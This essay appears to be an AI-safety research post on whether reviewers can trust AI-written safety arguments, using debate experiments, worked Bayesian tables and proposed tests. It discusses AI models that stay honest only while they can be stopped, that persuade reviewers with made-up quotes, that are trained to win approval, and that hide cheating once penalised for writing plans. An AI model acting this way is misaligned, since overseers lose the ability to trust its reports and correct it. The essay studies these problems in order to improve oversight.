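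A comment under Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about using AI to review research. The commenter can usually check whether a gap identified by a model is real, but cannot tell from a favorable review whether the model has overlooked something. Another reply suggests that it might be enough for an AI to raise important considerations about as well as human researchers do. This would make it a useful colleague, but human and AI reviewers could still overlook the same thing.

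Research by AI systems is therefore easier to trust when the systems look for dangers than when they give reassurance, provided that they have to demonstrate the danger. Carlsmith expects such research to remain valuable for finding evidence of danger even if the larger plan fails. Arguing that a danger exists is not enough, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to win with quibbles and made-up quotes.

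### One safety argument, taken apart

Suppose an AI system argues in a report that a new model will stay honest once it has power, because it was honest in every test. Reviewers can split this argument into what researchers can measure, what they can prove, and what remains a matter of judgment.

Researchers can measure how often the model lied. If it told no lies in 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it would lie in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. They can also check whether it lies more when a test looks more realistic, and whether the same tests catch models deliberately trained to lie.

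The 0.3% figure follows from a short mathematical proof, which a program such as Lean could check. But the proof assumes that the situations of interest resemble the tests, which Lean cannot establish. One obvious difference is that the model had no real power in the tests. People can judge only by argument whether it would behave the same way if it believed that nobody could stop it.

Bayes' rule shows how far the tests can get us. Suppose that before testing, reviewers consider three possibilities, with probabilities made up for this example:

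| Type of model | Probability before testing | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest whether or not anyone can stop it | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Honest only while someone can stop it | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Careless, and lies in 1% of tests | 20% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |

The tests practically rule out a careless liar, but they don't distinguish between the other two types, because both pass every time. Another million tests of the same kind would leave the probability of lasting honesty at 75%.

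The report might now include an argument that the model shows no sign of recognising tests, and that its training never gave it a reason to behave differently when unobserved. If this convinces the reviewers, the odds are multiplied by *t*/*f*, the ratio of their acceptance rate for true arguments to their acceptance rate for false ones. Nobody knows these rates for arguments about an AI's aims. The next table shows the results if the rates matched those in some of the earlier experiments.

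| Where the rates come from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Probability of lasting honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truth advantage | Any rate | The same rate | 75% |
| GPT-5 advising one person (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% | 79% |
| A human adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 86% |
| Debate about COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% | 88% |
| Debate about a hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 12% | 96% |

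If reviewers started this step with odds of three to one and wanted to be 99% sure, they would have to accept true arguments 33 times as often as false ones, for example 66% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. Even the most confident judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, who were right 94% of the time, reached a ratio of only about 16. If reviewers had started with odds of one to three, a debate as reliable as the one about the hidden story would leave them 71% sure.

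The debate figures may also overstate how well debate would work for a full safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate was designed for arguments whose conclusion follows logically from smaller claims. A safety assessment has to combine many uncertain estimates that depend on one another, and existing methods do not do this well.

Better evidence could still change the result. A tool that reliably showed whether a model had detected that it was being tested would help distinguish the two types that pass every test. Reviewers would also rely less on the written argument.

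### How far the experiments carry over

The rates in the table come from experiments that differ from a safety review. Some of the differences make people look better at judging arguments than they would be in a real review, and others make them look worse.

| Most experiments | Review of a conceptual alignment claim | How the experiments probably mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The question has a known answer | Nobody knows the answer | They overestimate the truth advantage |
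| Members of the public judge within minutes | Specialists can take days or weeks | They underestimate it |
| The AI has had no training against these judges | Developers may have trained the AI on reviewers' approval | They overestimate it |
| Experimenters tell the AI to defend a wrong answer | The AI may sincerely make a mistake | They overestimate how often people catch mistakes |
| Debaters quote a text the judge cannot see | Reviewers may have the evidence but disagree about what it means | They overestimate the benefit of debate |

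Questions with known answers are usually more demonstrable, since someone must have established the answer, but there are exceptions. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people did no better than guessing, so a specialist might have a better basis for judging an alignment claim than their participants had for answering those questions.

Time and expertise could make a large difference. Alignment specialists know which objections other researchers have raised and can ask for further experiments. But checking records and results helps them less when the remaining question is what the results mean.

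Training is probably the most worrying difference. Most of the persuaders in the human experiments were ordinary models told to persuade. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on approval raised the false acceptance rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. Further training against expert reviewers might raise it more, although nobody has tried this. But an AI that is not trying to mislead may defend false claims less often than the models in these experiments did.

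Experiments with hidden texts are relevant to the part of a safety review that examines records of an AI's behaviour. These records may run to millions of pages, so reviewers will depend on others to find the important passages. Two AIs that quote from the records would be in much the same position as the debaters with the story, if software verifies the quotes. The advantage of verified quotes disappears once both sides agree on what the records contain and disagree only about how the model would act with more power.

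Overall, the experiments probably overstate how well people would judge these claims. The effect of expertise could be large enough to reverse this, but no experiment has measured that effect.

### Testing reviewers on questions with withheld answers

Researchers could approximate a real safety review more closely by giving reviewers hard questions and withholding the known answers. One version is called *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of the reviewers and that of experts. Reviewers who could not judge a question alone do so with the AI's help, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the experts'. Carlsmith suggests a variant for string theory, in which physicists from other fields would use a capable AI to try to reproduce recent results that developers had kept out of its training data.

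Some alignment questions that people could once only argue about would suit such a test because experiments have since answered them. One is whether a model that writes down plans to cheat on a task will stop cheating if its developers penalise it for writing them, or will only stop mentioning it. Carlsmith says that a 2025 study by Baker and others showed that the penalty hides the cheating without removing it.

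An experiment could then work as follows:

1. Researchers collect many questions of this kind, along with an AI whose training data ends before the answers became known.
2. The AI argues as well as it can for the right answer with some reviewers and for the wrong answer with others.
3. Specialists who have not heard the results get a realistic amount of time to accept or reject the argument.
4. Researchers repeat the test with an opponent, a critic or verified quotes to see which of these widens the gap between the two acceptance rates.

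If specialists accepted 80% of the true arguments and 60% of the false ones, about 80 independent judgments of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Showing that they could reach the standard in the worked example would take more. Researchers would have to see reviewers reject about 150 false arguments in a row to be 95% confident that they accept fewer than 2% of them. The arguments would need to cover many different questions, because 150 people who all reject the same false argument may know the same fact. Alignment is a young field and may not have enough settled questions.

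Carlsmith suggests several other sources. Researchers could hide mistakes in philosophical arguments, ask for forecasts of events that have already happened but are missing from the AI's training data, or build simulated societies and have people predict what happens in them. In philosophy, experts often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the larger question. Ethics may be less suitable. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises the possibility that ethics is especially hard to evaluate, and that its answers are specific to humans rather than objectively correct. A test based on experts' answers would then measure agreement with the experts, which may not be the same as being right.

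Researchers could also test the claim about lasting honesty on cases where they know the answer. They could train some models to lie only when they see signs that nobody is watching, and train others without this flaw. An AI would argue that each model is reliably honest, and reviewers would decide which arguments to believe. Researchers could then measure how often reviewers believed the argument for a dishonest model. This would give an error rate for at least this kind of dishonesty, though a model that became dishonest by accident might be harder to recognise.

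A safety assessment also requires reviewers to combine many papers, and tests of single arguments don't measure how well they do this. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team tell an AI to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with an AI's help. They also suggest testing whether AI agents can predict groups of related events, because an agent that treats related events as independent would become overconfident.

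Good results on these tests would not prove that reviewers can be trusted with open questions, because the questions researchers have found a way to check may be easier to judge than the ones that remain. But if specialists often accepted false arguments about questions that experiments had already settled, there would be little reason to expect them to do better where no experiment is possible.
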